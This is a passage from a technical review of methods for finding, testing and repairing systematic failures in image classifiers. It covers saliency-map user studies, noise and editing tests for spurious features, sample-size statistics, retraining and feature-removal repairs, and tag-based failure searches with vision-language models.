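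Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed here because, as with the highlighted hogs, they show where to look but not what to look for. The maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, but this is weak evidence at best, because there were only three tasks and they differed in many other ways.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, provide cleaner evidence because they controlled how accurate the maps were. They used line graphs instead of photographs so the 200 participants could not rely on what they already knew. A simulated classifier sorted the graphs by whether a short section contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted that section. Each participant practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the answers for 20 more.

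Participants were right 69% of the time with perfectly placed heatmaps, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 63% when the highlighted area overlapped the true section by 85%. It fell to 54% and 53% at overlaps of 70% and 55%, so a modest error in a heatmap's position can make it nearly useless.

The researchers also asked participants to describe the rule, which is close to what a Barlow annotator does. Of the 51 people who saw perfect heatmaps, 14 described it correctly, 31 described a wrong rule and 6 described none. Even among the 23 people who got at least 80% of their predictions right, only 12 could name the rule. Annotators of photographs may do better, because peaks and valleys in an abstract graph may be harder to put into words than buckles or greenery. But most of the participants in this study described a wrong rule even with feedback and perfect heatmaps.

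### Spotting individual errors

People might also use a saliency map to judge whether a particular answer is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with one explanation and said whether the classifier was right. They did not see the class names, so they had to rely on the explanation.

Participants shown Grad-CAM maps for photographs of birds accepted 72% of the correct answers and 67% of the wrong ones. If half of the answers were wrong, their judgements would be right 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. For ImageNet photographs, they accepted 71% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones.

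In another task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and chose the correct class. They succeeded 71% of the time for birds that the classifier had recognised and 26% of the time for birds it had misclassified, where guessing would give 25%. For the misclassified birds, they identified the class the classifier had chosen 54% of the time, so the maps helped them work out the classifier's answer but not whether it was right.

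*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, found that other kinds of explanation usually helped people more than the maps did. In one of the experiments, showing people the maps together with the classifier's predictions and scores made diagnoses more accurate, but showing the maps alone did not.

Part of the problem may be that the maps contain little information about errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this without human readers in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They measured how strongly each map concentrated on a chosen part of the chest, and used this score to help predict errors in 303,768 decisions from each of two networks. Adding the score to the network's confidence never raised the detector's area under the curve by more than 0.011, on a scale where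 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one network, strong concentration went with correct answers at one hospital and with errors at another. A radiologist might notice things that the score doesn't measure, but a rule such as "trust the answer if the map is on the lungs" seems unsafe.

This matters less for Barlow, which uses the labels to identify wrong answers. Its annotators have to explain a group of errors rather than detect individual ones.

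### Finding spurious features

The husky experiment shows that maps can reveal a spurious background. Whether people then act on what they see is less certain.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with machine learning experience, to imagine testing dog-breed classifiers for a company. Participants saw photographs, the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then rated how ready the classifier was to sell, from 1 to 5. One classifier was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The table gives the average ratings.

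| Map | Normal classifier | Classifier trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the second classifier did not highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended it. When the maps were made with integrated gradients, participants rated it slightly higher than the normal classifier. They were much quicker to reject classifiers that gave obviously wrong answers, such as one trained on random labels, and they said they relied more on the answers than on the maps.

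The lower ratings with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad suggest that these maps helped, but the photographs had changed too. Participants may have become suspicious because every beagle was standing in a canyon. A group that saw the same photographs without maps would have shown whether the maps made a difference.

The later study of planted artefacts by Adebayo and colleagues did include such a group. Its participants also rated dog-breed classifiers, and the researchers warned one of two groups that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. For a classifier that did, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned. Participants clearly rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2, only when they had both the warning and the results of the concept test TCAV.

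In an earlier experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, 50 crowd workers used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They chose correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Some newer studies ask easier questions. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which of two objects in a photograph a map highlighted. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether a map gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classifier. A person could answer correctly in the first study, or give high ratings in the second, and still misdescribe a failure. Baer and colleagues found that 37% of the people with the least accurate heatmaps felt they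 understood the classifier, although their predictions were hardly better than guesses.

### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. An annotator who has decided that a feature detects buckles may see buckles in every highlighted region and overlook photographs that have none.

Kim and colleagues attribute their participants' readiness to accept wrong answers to this bias. Their evidence doesn't quite establish it, because no group judged the answers without explanations. People may assume that a classifier is usually right. *IKIWISI* (2025) describes more specific habits among people who judged a vision-language model from a coloured grid of its predictions. Some checked only the first one or two cells in a row, and some ignored cells that differed from the rest.

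Having people compare several explanations instead of approving one might help. Kim and colleagues designed their four-map task partly for this reason. The task removes the temptation to say yes, but it can't supply information that the maps lack, as the 26% success rate on misclassified birds shows. Warning people seems to work no better, at least with SmoothGrad maps.

Johnson and colleagues propose showing people counterexamples to their descriptions. Most existing tools instead search for more images like the ones that suggested the description. If someone described a failure as "giraffes near trees", a better tool would look for images in which the network had correctly detected giraffes near trees. None of the experiments described here tested whether this leads to more correct descriptions. In the *IKIWISI* study, people who inspected an odd-looking prediction and found it correct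 became much more confident in the model, so a few striking counterexamples might also lead someone to drop a correct description.

Another proposal is to let people test a description as soon as they have written it. One of Johnson and colleagues' participants asked to retrieve other images to see how good their description was. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) explored a related idea with 24 participants, who could edit a picture of a bird and see how the prediction and explanation changed. But the explanations were mock-ups, so the study can't show whether such editing helps people find a real classifier's faults.

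Even a small test could catch many mistakes. Suppose the network finds 83% of giraffes, and someone draws ten random photographs of giraffes near trees. If trees make no difference, the network will miss five or more less than 2% of the time. If it finds only 40% of giraffes near trees, it will miss five or more about 83% of the time. The photographs must be a random sample of those that fit the description, because a search that favours errors would bring back the original problem.

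Quick tests also make it easy to keep rewording a description until it passes. If someone tried 20 unrelated descriptions that made no difference to the network, at least one would pass this test about 29% of the time. The final wording therefore needs to be tested on photographs that weren't used to choose it.

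## Testing a suspected failure and repairing the model

Suppose an engineer suspects that ResNet-50 fails on purses without buckles. Before repairing the model, the engineer should check whether the error rate is higher on new images of such purses and whether the missing buckle causes the errors.

### Comparing error rates on new images

The description has to become a rule that other people can apply. With "no buckle", it's unclear how to sort a photograph that shows a half-hidden buckle or a metal clasp. A clearer rule might be "no part of a buckle is visible, and clasps and zips don't count as buckles". Two people can then sort the same 50 photographs without seeing the classifier's answers. If they often disagree, the rule is still too vague.

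Next, the engineer collects purse photographs that played no part in the training or the search, and chooses them without consulting the classifier or feature 1456. Suppose the classifier misses 70 of 200 purses without a buckle (35%) and 42 of 200 with one (21%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of photographs. This gives 14 ± 8.7 points, or 5.3 to 22.7. The difference is probably real, but it could well be smaller than 10 points.

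The number of photographs needed in each group to detect a difference d is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) ÷ d²

The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For error rates of 31% and 21%, n is about 300. For a 90% chance, n would be about 400.

If matching photographs are scarce, a larger comparison group helps only up to a point. With fewer than 168 photographs of purses without a buckle, the chance of detecting this gap stays below 80%, however many photographs of purses with a buckle are added. Showing that a gap is larger than 10 points takes even more photographs, about 1,900 in each group if the true gap is 14 points.

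The labels also need checking, because a correct answer to a wrongly labelled image counts as an error, so a search for errors also collects bad labels. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) studied a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. One of them examined 100 of the model's apparent failures on questions generated from image annotations. Only 45 were clear errors by the model, while in 37 the stored answer was wrong (95% interval 28% to 47%) and the other 18 were ambiguous. In an ordinary sample of question pairs, the stored answers conflicted with human answers only 17% of the time.

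The engineer should therefore check the labels of all the new photographs. Checking only the errors would bias the result, because it would miss images where the classifier and the label are wrong in the same way.

Even a clear difference in error rates doesn't show that buckles affect the classifier. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* notes that an image can belong to several slices at once. For example, purses without buckles may also be softer or photographed from farther away. The engineer can compare purses of similar shape and size, but can match them only on properties that someone recorded. Changing the image gives stronger evidence.

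### Adding noise to part of an image

Singla and Feizi built Salient ImageNet for this kind of test. After crowd workers had labelled features as core or spurious, the two researchers used each feature's saliency map as a mask m, with values from 0 to 1, and altered the image x:

x′ = x + σ (z ⊙ m)

Here z is noise drawn separately for every pixel value from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in the brightest part of the map and 0.05 where the mask is 0.2.

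At this strength, a person can still recognise the content. Singla and Feizi decided against blacking out the regions, because the networks had not been trained on images with black patches and might fail for that reason alone.

This test produced the drake result. Noise on any one spurious feature lowered ResNet-50's 95.4% accuracy on drakes by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any one core feature lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature did.

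To summarise the results for a whole network, Singla and Feizi defined core accuracy as the network's accuracy when noise covers the spurious regions, and spurious accuracy as its accuracy when noise covers the core regions. If an image had several spurious masks, they combined them by taking the highest value at each pixel. A network that relies on the objects themselves should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

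Noise lowered the accuracy of four standard networks by similar amounts whichever kind of region it covered. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks didn't distinguish between the two kinds. However, loose masks could produce the same result. The maps are coarse, so a mask for water may also cover much of the duck.

Another weakness is that larger masks add more noise. At full strength, a mask over half the image adds twice as much noise, measured by l2 distance, as a mask over an eighth of it. Water usually takes up more of a photograph than a bird's head does, which could exaggerate the measured effect of water. Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with similar average amounts of noise and found similar trends, so mask size probably doesn't explain the main result.

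Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found further problems when they extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes. The original method measured core and spurious accuracy on different images, and partly on different classes, since 985 classes had a core feature but only 357 had a spurious one. The revised test uses the same images for both and treats everything outside the core mask as spurious. It also enlarges the core mask, which often missed part of the object, by replacing each value with the highest one in the surrounding 5-by-5 square. Repeating this 15 times lets the mask grow by up to 30 pixels in every direction.

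They also wanted to avoid confusing reliance on the object with general resistance to noise, so they introduced relative core sensitivity (RCS):

RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) ÷ (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

where ā is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. A network with accuracies of 90% and 80% scores 0.33, while one with 60% and 50% scores only 0.11, although both have a gap of 10 points.

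EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 had almost the same ordinary accuracy but differed by more than 9 points in core accuracy. Robust ResNets had an average RCS of 0.38, compared with 0.44 for standard ones. An engineer should therefore run the noise test on the network that will be deployed, even if the masks come from a robust one.

An engineer can also adapt the noise test to a feature such as the buckle. The engineer would take images of purses that the classifier recognises and add noise to the buckle in one copy and to an equally large part of the purse in another. If both copies caused the same number of new errors, the test would give no reason to single out the buckle. The second copy is necessary because noise not only removes information but also adds a texture that may disturb the network wherever it appears.

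### Editing or replacing the attribute

Editing a photograph can test a more specific claim than adding noise can. Wong and colleagues got their network to classify pictures of other things as "ballplayer" by adding chain-link fences and as "snorkel" by adding water. This worked consistently for the version of the network with a sparse last layer, but only sometimes for the original. They published examples rather than a success rate, so the experiment shows that these additions can change a classification but not how often they do.

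For the purse, an engineer could photograph 100 purses with their buckles showing, then cover the buckles with matching material and photograph them again. Suppose the classifier recognises 18 of the purses only with the buckle showing and 4 only with it covered. Covering the buckle then raises the error rate by 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 23. This estimate from 200 photographs is as precise as the earlier one from 400 because each purse serves as its own control, which also rules out differences in shape, size and background. The covering itself may cause errors, so it helps to test the same material elsewhere on a few purses.

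Neuhaus and colleagues used real photographs rather than altered images. They argue that noise and masks require accurate outlines, which are expensive, and that blacking out an object still leaves its shape visible. They searched a collection of 9 million photographs for ones that showed a spurious feature without the class object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. For each of 100 features, they kept 75 photographs that two people had checked.

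They then measured how well a classifier's score for "hummingbird" separated real hummingbirds from these photographs. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random hummingbird photograph scores higher than a random photograph of the spurious feature. An AUC of 1 would mean that every hummingbird photograph scores higher than every photograph of the feature. The average AUC over the 100 classes was 0.630 for their robust ResNet-50 and 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate standard network.

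These photographs show that a bird feeder alone can trigger the wrong answer, but not how often this happens, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had misclassified. The engineer would need a random sample of bird feeder photographs to estimate an error rate. The method also tests only for false alarms, so it wouldn't reveal that a network misses hummingbirds when there is no feeder.

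### Matching the repair to the cause

If the error rates differ but changing the attribute has no effect, the attribute is probably only correlated with the real cause, and the engineer should look through the images again to find that cause. If changing the attribute does have an effect, the right repair depends on why the attribute causes errors.

When the training data nearly always show an object in one form or setting, the obvious repair is to add more varied photographs. For example, Wong and colleagues suggest adding photographs of maracas without red tips, because their network had misclassified other images containing red tips as maracas. The Barlow paper suggested masking an overemphasized feature, such as the buckle, during training, but did not test this.

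Sometimes the classes cause the failure, as with the gaze network that had no class for looking straight ahead. The maillots that ResNet-50 misses two thirds of the time may be a similar case. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that ImageNet has two classes called "maillot", and separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". If a network is choosing between two names for the same thing, it makes sense to merge the classes, and adding photographs with less water would help little.

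The fault may also lie in how the network was deployed. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), an AI agent edited the weights of two networks to undo deployment faults such as a rotated input. It succeeded in 41 of 42 runs when it was told that a fault existed. When it wasn't told whether there was a fault, it left all six fault-free networks unchanged. Such faults are worth ruling out before paying for new training data.

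### Retraining on images that resemble the failures

HUDD, the method that clusters saliency maps of misclassified images, also uses the clusters to choose new training images. Fahmy and colleagues collect a large set of unlabelled images, compute their saliency maps and assign each image to the cluster containing the most similar error. HUDD then selects a limited number of images from each cluster, in proportion to the cluster's share of the errors, and people label only those. The program duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, then retrains the network on the old and new images.

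For comparison, Fahmy and colleagues had people label the same number of randomly chosen images. One baseline used all of these images for training, and the other used only those the network had got wrong. Both duplicated images to match the number HUDD used. The table shows average test accuracy over ten repetitions.

| Network's task | Images labelled | Before | HUDD | Better baseline | HUDD's lead, in points |
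|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 1,615 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% | 0.43 |
| Open or closed eyes | 160 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 481 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 1.40 |
| Facial landmarks | 502 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 704 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% | 0.30 |
| Glasses | 258 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 0.37 |

The head-pose network gained 24 points, but the better baseline achieved 94% of that gain without any clusters. The training set had only six face models and the new images showed two others, so almost any sample of the new images would probably have helped. The clusters contributed at most about 2 points on any task.

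Even this small lead may be an overestimate. HUDD selected images that resembled the errors in the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues then measured the improvement on the same test set. The random baselines selected images without using those errors.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether HUDD repaired the rarer failures. An average head-pose cluster contained 93 errors, about 3% of the test images, so fixing every error in one cluster would barely change overall accuracy. Error rates for each kind of failure, before and after retraining, would have shown whether the clusters helped reduce the failures they represented.

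Qi and Wang separated the effect of choosing failures from the effect of adding data. Their questions came in pairs, such as whether a car is above a skateboard and whether the car is below it, and the model had to get both right. They trained one copy of the model on 12,000 pairs that it had failed and another on 12,000 pairs drawn regardless of failure, after removing pairs with doubtful labels from both sets. The copy trained on failures scored 8.5 points higher on new failures but only 0.8 points higher on ordinary pairs (interval −0.8 to 2.5). Selecting failures therefore helped mainly with questions like those selected.

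Skipping the label check reduced accuracy on ordinary pairs. A copy trained on unchecked failures got 80.8% of them right, compared with 87.4% before any training and 92.4% for the copy trained on checked failures.

### Generating images for a diagnosed group

*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates the missing training images instead of collecting them. It finds rare attributes on which the classifier has low accuracy, then uses an image generator to add those attributes to existing training photographs while keeping the outlines. A vision-language model discards images that lack the attribute or no longer show the right object.

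In one experiment, a small network trained on ten ImageNet classes, including purses, did badly on pink objects and on fabric. Adding 100 generated images to the 10,400 originals raised accuracy from 69.90% to 74.76% on pink objects, from 65.85% to 75.61% on fabric, and from 71.81% to 74.08% overall. Accuracy on objects photographed against rocks, which the repair did not target, stayed the same.

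However, the groups were small. The percentages for pink objects correspond to 72 correct answers out of 103 before the repair and 77 after, a net gain of five. Even if the repair caused no new errors, five changes in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also used the same validation images to pick the weak groups and to score the repair. A group may look weak partly because one training run went badly for it by chance, and such a group would tend to improve after any retraining. Training a few more networks on the original photographs would show the size of this effect.

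A second experiment provides some evidence that it helps to diagnose which groups a model fails on before adding data. The experiment used a network that judges whether people are wearing lipstick. Red and yellow hair were both rare, but the network's accuracy was low only for people with yellow hair. Adding generated pictures of people with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points, while adding pictures of people with red hair lowered accuracy on that group by 0.81 points. The weak group could have improved by chance, so this comparison also needs repeated runs.

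Engineers can also give existing images more weight in further training. *GH-ESD* (2025) found that an object detector often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. Giving such images more weight made the detector better at finding bicycles. The published improvement covers all bicycles, so it doesn't show how much detection of the partly hidden ones improved.

### Reducing reliance on the surroundings

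Core Risk Minimization turns the noise test into a training method. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi want a network to give the right answer however much noise covers everything outside the object:

min over θ of E[ ℓ( f_θ( x + z ⊙ (1 − c) ), y ) ]

Here c is the core mask, z is random noise, f_θ is the network with weights θ, and ℓ is the loss for label y. If an image has no mask, c is set to 1 everywhere, and this becomes ordinary training.

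In practice, networks learned to expect the noise and did worse on clean images, so the researchers left it out of randomly chosen batches. They also tried penalising the network when small changes outside the object would alter its loss:

penalty = ‖ (1 − c) ⊙ ∇ₓℓ ‖²

where ∇ₓℓ measures how the loss responds to each pixel. The table shows averages over four training runs of a ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
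|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% |
| Noise | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% |
| Penalty | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% |
| Noise and penalty | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% |

Noise alone lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points, but the combination raised core accuracy by nearly 12 points without that loss. Spurious accuracy fell, so the network hadn't just become resistant to noise everywhere. It may still have learned to ignore only noisy backgrounds, because the training and the test used the same kind of noise. Photographs of drakes on grass would better test whether it now recognises the bird.

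This method wouldn't fix the failure on purses, because the buckle is part of the object and so falls inside the core mask. The training might even increase the network's reliance on the buckle. An engineer would have to add the noise to the buckle instead.

Neuhaus and colleagues' repair, SpuFix, needs no retraining. Their analysis splits a class score into contributions α_l, and SpuFix subtracts those from spurious components whenever they are positive:

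new score = old score − Σ_l max(α_l, 0)

A bird feeder then no longer raises the score for "hummingbird" through that component. For the robust ResNet-50, the average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763 and ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues consider some of this drop desirable, because the network had been predicting classes such as "puck" from the surroundings when the object wasn't visible.

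They also transferred the repair to other networks by finding the direction in each one's features that varied most closely with the original component. ConvNeXt-L improved from 0.803 to 0.819, and none of the large networks changed by more than 0.1 points in accuracy. The gain for the robust network is probably larger than it would be on a random sample, because the researchers used the same components to find the test photographs. SpuFix only removes support for a class, so it can reduce false alarms but can't help a network recognise a monastery without greenery.

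### Measuring again

After the repair, the engineer should repeat the comparison on new photographs and check both error rates, because the gap between them can narrow when the lower rate rises. Suppose that 900 of 1,300 purses have no buckle, and that a repair lowers their error rate from 35% to 28% but raises the rate for the other 400 from 21% to 28%. The gap is gone and total errors have fallen from 399 to 364, but the network misclassifies 28 more of the purses with buckles. It may also label more backpacks as purses, which only the prediction grouping would reveal.

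Qi and Wang's results show that testing a model only on failures can be badly misleading. Their trained model got 82.8% of new failures right, up from 10.0% before training, and 88.9% of those involving negation, such as "Is there no toaster in the picture?" But its accuracy on ordinary negation questions fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. The whole loss came from questions about absent objects, which made up only 6% of the negation questions in its training. The model had partly learned to answer from the wording. A simple program given the questions without the pictures got 73.2% of the failure pairs right.

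Counting fixed and newly broken answers separately makes such damage easier to see. On ordinary pairs, the training fixed 74% of the model's errors and broke 4.9% of its correct answers. Most answers were already correct, so these percentages correspond to roughly 69 pairs fixed and 32 broken out of 747.

Accuracy on other tasks can also fall after a repair. In Qi and Wang's experiment, accuracy on questions that required comparing two images fell from 74.3% to 49.6%. It fell just as far in a control trained only on the general examples they had mixed in to preserve the model's other abilities, so training on the failures did not cause the drop.

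An engineer therefore needs at least two comparison networks, one retrained without the new images and one retrained with the same number of randomly chosen images. Each needs several training runs because results can vary a good deal between runs. If the engineer uses the new photographs to choose between repairs, the final measurement requires another set of photographs that nobody has looked at.

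## Using vision-language models in place of annotators

Vision-language models are networks trained on images and text together. Some, such as CLIP, turn images and sentences into lists of numbers, which are similar when a sentence fits an image. Others write text about images. These models can now name the attributes in an image, describe what the images in a cluster share, and propose explanations and test them on new images. In Barlow, people do the naming and describing, and any testing comes later.

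*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes slice-then-tag methods, which group images and then describe each group, from tag-then-slice methods, which describe every image in words before looking for failures. Barlow is closer to slice-then-tag, because its annotators name a feature only after the decision tree has selected it.

### Words before failures

The clearest reversal of Barlow's order comes from Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*. Their method goes back to the order of Pandora, which also started from words, but a tagging model called RAM supplies the words instead of crowd workers. It works as follows:

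1. RAM tags every image with words such as "orange", "grass" or "walking".
2. For each class, the program drops tags that occur in too few images. The cutoff is 50, 100 or 200, depending on the dataset, and leaves about 100 tags per class.
3. The program goes through the combinations of up to four tags and measures the classifier's accuracy on the images that have all of them.
4. It keeps each combination that meets the conditions for a failure mode.

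For a set of tags T in a class with overall accuracy A, the conditions are:

- at least s images have all the tags in T
- accuracy(T) ≤ A − a
- accuracy(T without t) ≥ accuracy(T) + b, for every tag t in T

In most of the experiments, a is 30 percentage points and s is between 30 and 100 images. The value of b is 10 points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four. The condition on b keeps unnecessary tags out of the description. For example, if apes on branches were no harder to classify when the image was also tagged "green", adding that tag would only make the description longer.

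One of the classifiers was a ResNet-50 trained on Living17, a dataset that groups ImageNet photographs into 17 broad animal classes. It recognised 86.23% of all apes but only 41.88% of black apes hanging from a branch. The table shows its accuracy on images that the search had not used.

| Tags present | Accuracy on unseen apes |
|---|---|
| hang, branch, black | 41.18% |
| hang, branch | 56.33% |
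| hang, black | 56.25% |
| branch, black | 54.67% |
| black | 73.21% |
| hang | 70.09% |
| branch | 69.23% |

Removing any one of the three tags raises accuracy by at least 13 points, so all three are needed to produce the severe failure. A method that considered one tag at a time would have found three mild problems and missed the severe failure that the tags produce together.

### Every combination, or one tree

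A hundred tags form about 4.1 million combinations of up to four tags. The search is still fast, partly because the program skips combinations that few images have. On Living17's 88,400 images, it found 132 failure modes in under five minutes.

A decision tree picks its tests one at a time, so it can miss two attributes that matter only in combination. An exhaustive search will find them if both have tags. PRIME's groups can also overlap, whereas a tree puts each image in exactly one leaf. Overlap lets one photograph count towards several problems, but it also produces repetition. For the class "cat", the published list includes both "tiger + walk" and "bengal tiger + walk", each with an accuracy of 28.57%. These are presumably the same photographs, so the figure of 132 overstates the number of separate problems.

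PRIME also accepts much smaller groups than Barlow. Living17 has 5,200 images per class on average, so an ape class of that size would have about 716 errors. A group of 30 images with 15 errors could pass PRIME's conditions while containing only 2% of those errors. To pass Barlow's coverage threshold, a group would need at least 143 errors. PRIME is therefore better at finding rare, severe failures, while Barlow is better at finding failures that account for much of the total error.

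The most important difference is that PRIME's conditions apply only to tags that are present, while a tree can also use the absence of an attribute by following a path on which a feature is low. Nearly all of Barlow's published rules rely on low features, so PRIME would miss the purses without buckles unless they shared something visible. An engineer could add a "no buckle" tag to every purse that RAM had not tagged with "buckle", but this would also tag purses whose buckles RAM had failed to detect.

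Trying so many combinations makes chance findings a bigger problem than they are for a decision tree. For a class with the apes' accuracy, a random group of 30 images would meet the second condition only about once in 70,000 draws, but there are millions of combinations. Most have too few images to qualify and the third condition removes others, so the number of false discoveries is hard to calculate. Checking the results on new images is the only practical way to find out how many there are.

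### What the checks on new images establish

Most of the failure modes passed that check, too many for chance to explain. On unseen Living17 images, about 86% of them had accuracy at least 25 points below their class's. On CelebA, where a classifier sorted faces into young and old, 79% had a drop of at least 20 points. Across datasets and settings, the correlation between the original drop and the new one ranged from 0.60 to 0.85.

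However, RAM tagged both sets of images. If it uses a word oddly in the first set, it will do the same in the second, and the failure mode will still pass. For example, the classifier recognises 84% of wolves but only 55% of those tagged "hide". The word could refer to a wolf that is partly out of sight or to an animal's skin, and each meaning would require different photographs. A person could probably tell which meaning is right by looking at a few dozen of the images.

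Rezaei and colleagues also tested their descriptions on generated images. For each class, they took two failure modes and two combinations of tags on which the classifier made no errors. ChatGPT turned the tags into captions, and an image generator trained further on Living17 made 50 pictures for each caption. The classifier generally did worse on the pictures for the failure modes. This test doesn't depend on RAM's use of words, but it adds a new source of error, because ChatGPT has to infer how the words fit together. For example, it turned the class "ape" and the tag "sky" into "a photo of an ape in the sky".

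The researchers acknowledge that a tag such as "white" may describe the animal, the background or something else in the picture, so their own descriptions only list the words.

They also compared RAM's tags with human judgement on 100 butterfly photographs, using 55 tags. On average, 87% of the tags that RAM assigned were correct, and it assigned 82% of the tags that applied. If RAM missed each tag independently, it would assign all three tags to only about 55% of the photographs that showed all three attributes, and the share would be lower for longer combinations. Dim or cluttered photographs may well confuse both RAM and the classifier, in which case the photographs that RAM missed would include many of the classifier's errors.

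The list for "cat" shows another reason to look at the pictures. The low-accuracy groups include "tiger + walk", "bengal tiger + grass", "habitat" and "zoo", and some of these photographs may show real tigers mislabelled as cats. If so, the labels are wrong rather than the classifier, and training it on more such images would make it worse.

### Nearness in feature space

Rezaei and colleagues had another reason to start with words. Domino and similar methods cluster images by their CLIP embeddings, assuming that images with nearby embeddings look alike in ways people can describe. To test this assumption, the researchers used CelebA, where every image is labelled for 40 visible attributes, and CUB-200, a collection of bird images labelled for 312.

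They measured the distance between pairs of images in CLIP's feature space, then calculated how often a pair with shared attributes was farther apart than a random pair. If shared attributes had no effect on distance, this would happen half the time.

| Pairs of images | Average distance | Farther apart than a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, any | 9.49 | 50% |
| Faces, at least 5 shared attributes | 8.89 | 34% |
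| Faces, at least 7 | 8.32 | 25% |
| Birds, any | 7.37 | 50% |
| Birds, at least 15 | 6.29 | 30% |
| Birds, at least 24 | 3.42 | 12% |

Nearness is therefore informative but unreliable, because a cluster of nearby faces will probably leave out many with the relevant attribute and include others without it.

In a second test, the researchers took the 50 nearest neighbours of a random face and counted the attributes that at least 80% of them shared. The average was 2.9, compared with 7.6 when they picked the images with the most attributes in common. This comparison is less convincing, because a set chosen to maximise shared attributes is bound to have more of them. Fifty random faces would have been a more useful baseline.

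Domino's captions for the same Living17 classifier illustrate the problem. Those for groups of foxes included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". The fault may lie more in how Domino picks its text than in its clusters, since Johnson and colleagues found that people could describe the clusters correctly fairly often. The result also isn't evidence against Barlow, because Barlow applies thresholds to single features and never measures distances between images.

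### Failures planted in chest X-ray classifiers

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* extends Domino to use text that hospitals have but most image collections lack: radiologists' reports and the technical data stored with each X-ray. A medical vision-language model converts the image, report and technical data into embeddings, which the method clusters as Domino does.

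To test the method, the researchers trained classifiers with a known fault:

- A classifier for collapsed lungs learned to associate tubes and other devices with healthy patients.
- A classifier for enlarged hearts saw very few positive examples taken from the side.
- A classifier for any abnormality learned from frontal images in which 30% of the positive labels were wrong.

They repeated each experiment 100 times, with 1,000 training and 300 test images. The score is the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the group with the planted fault. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that have the attribute in question.

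| Information used | Devices | Side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Technical data | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Report and technical data | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Image and technical data | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Technical data alone did best on side views because the data include the X-ray's direction, which identifies the view. With wrong labels, the same data produced no usable cluster in more than half of the runs. For two of the faults, using all three sources was worse than using only the report and technical data.

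The scores are also optimistic, because the researchers reported the best of up to five clusters in each run. They could identify the best one because they had planted the fault, but an engineer looking for an unknown fault would have to inspect every cluster.

To explain a cluster of errors, the program finds words that are more prominent in the text for those errors than in the text for correctly classified images of the same class. For the devices, it found words such as "tube" and "line", and for the side views "lateral". For the wrong labels it found "portable", which would explain little to an engineer who didn't know, as a radiologist would, that portable machines take frontal X-rays. Doctors wrote the reports that these words came from, so human description is still part of the method.

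### Dogs and military vehicles

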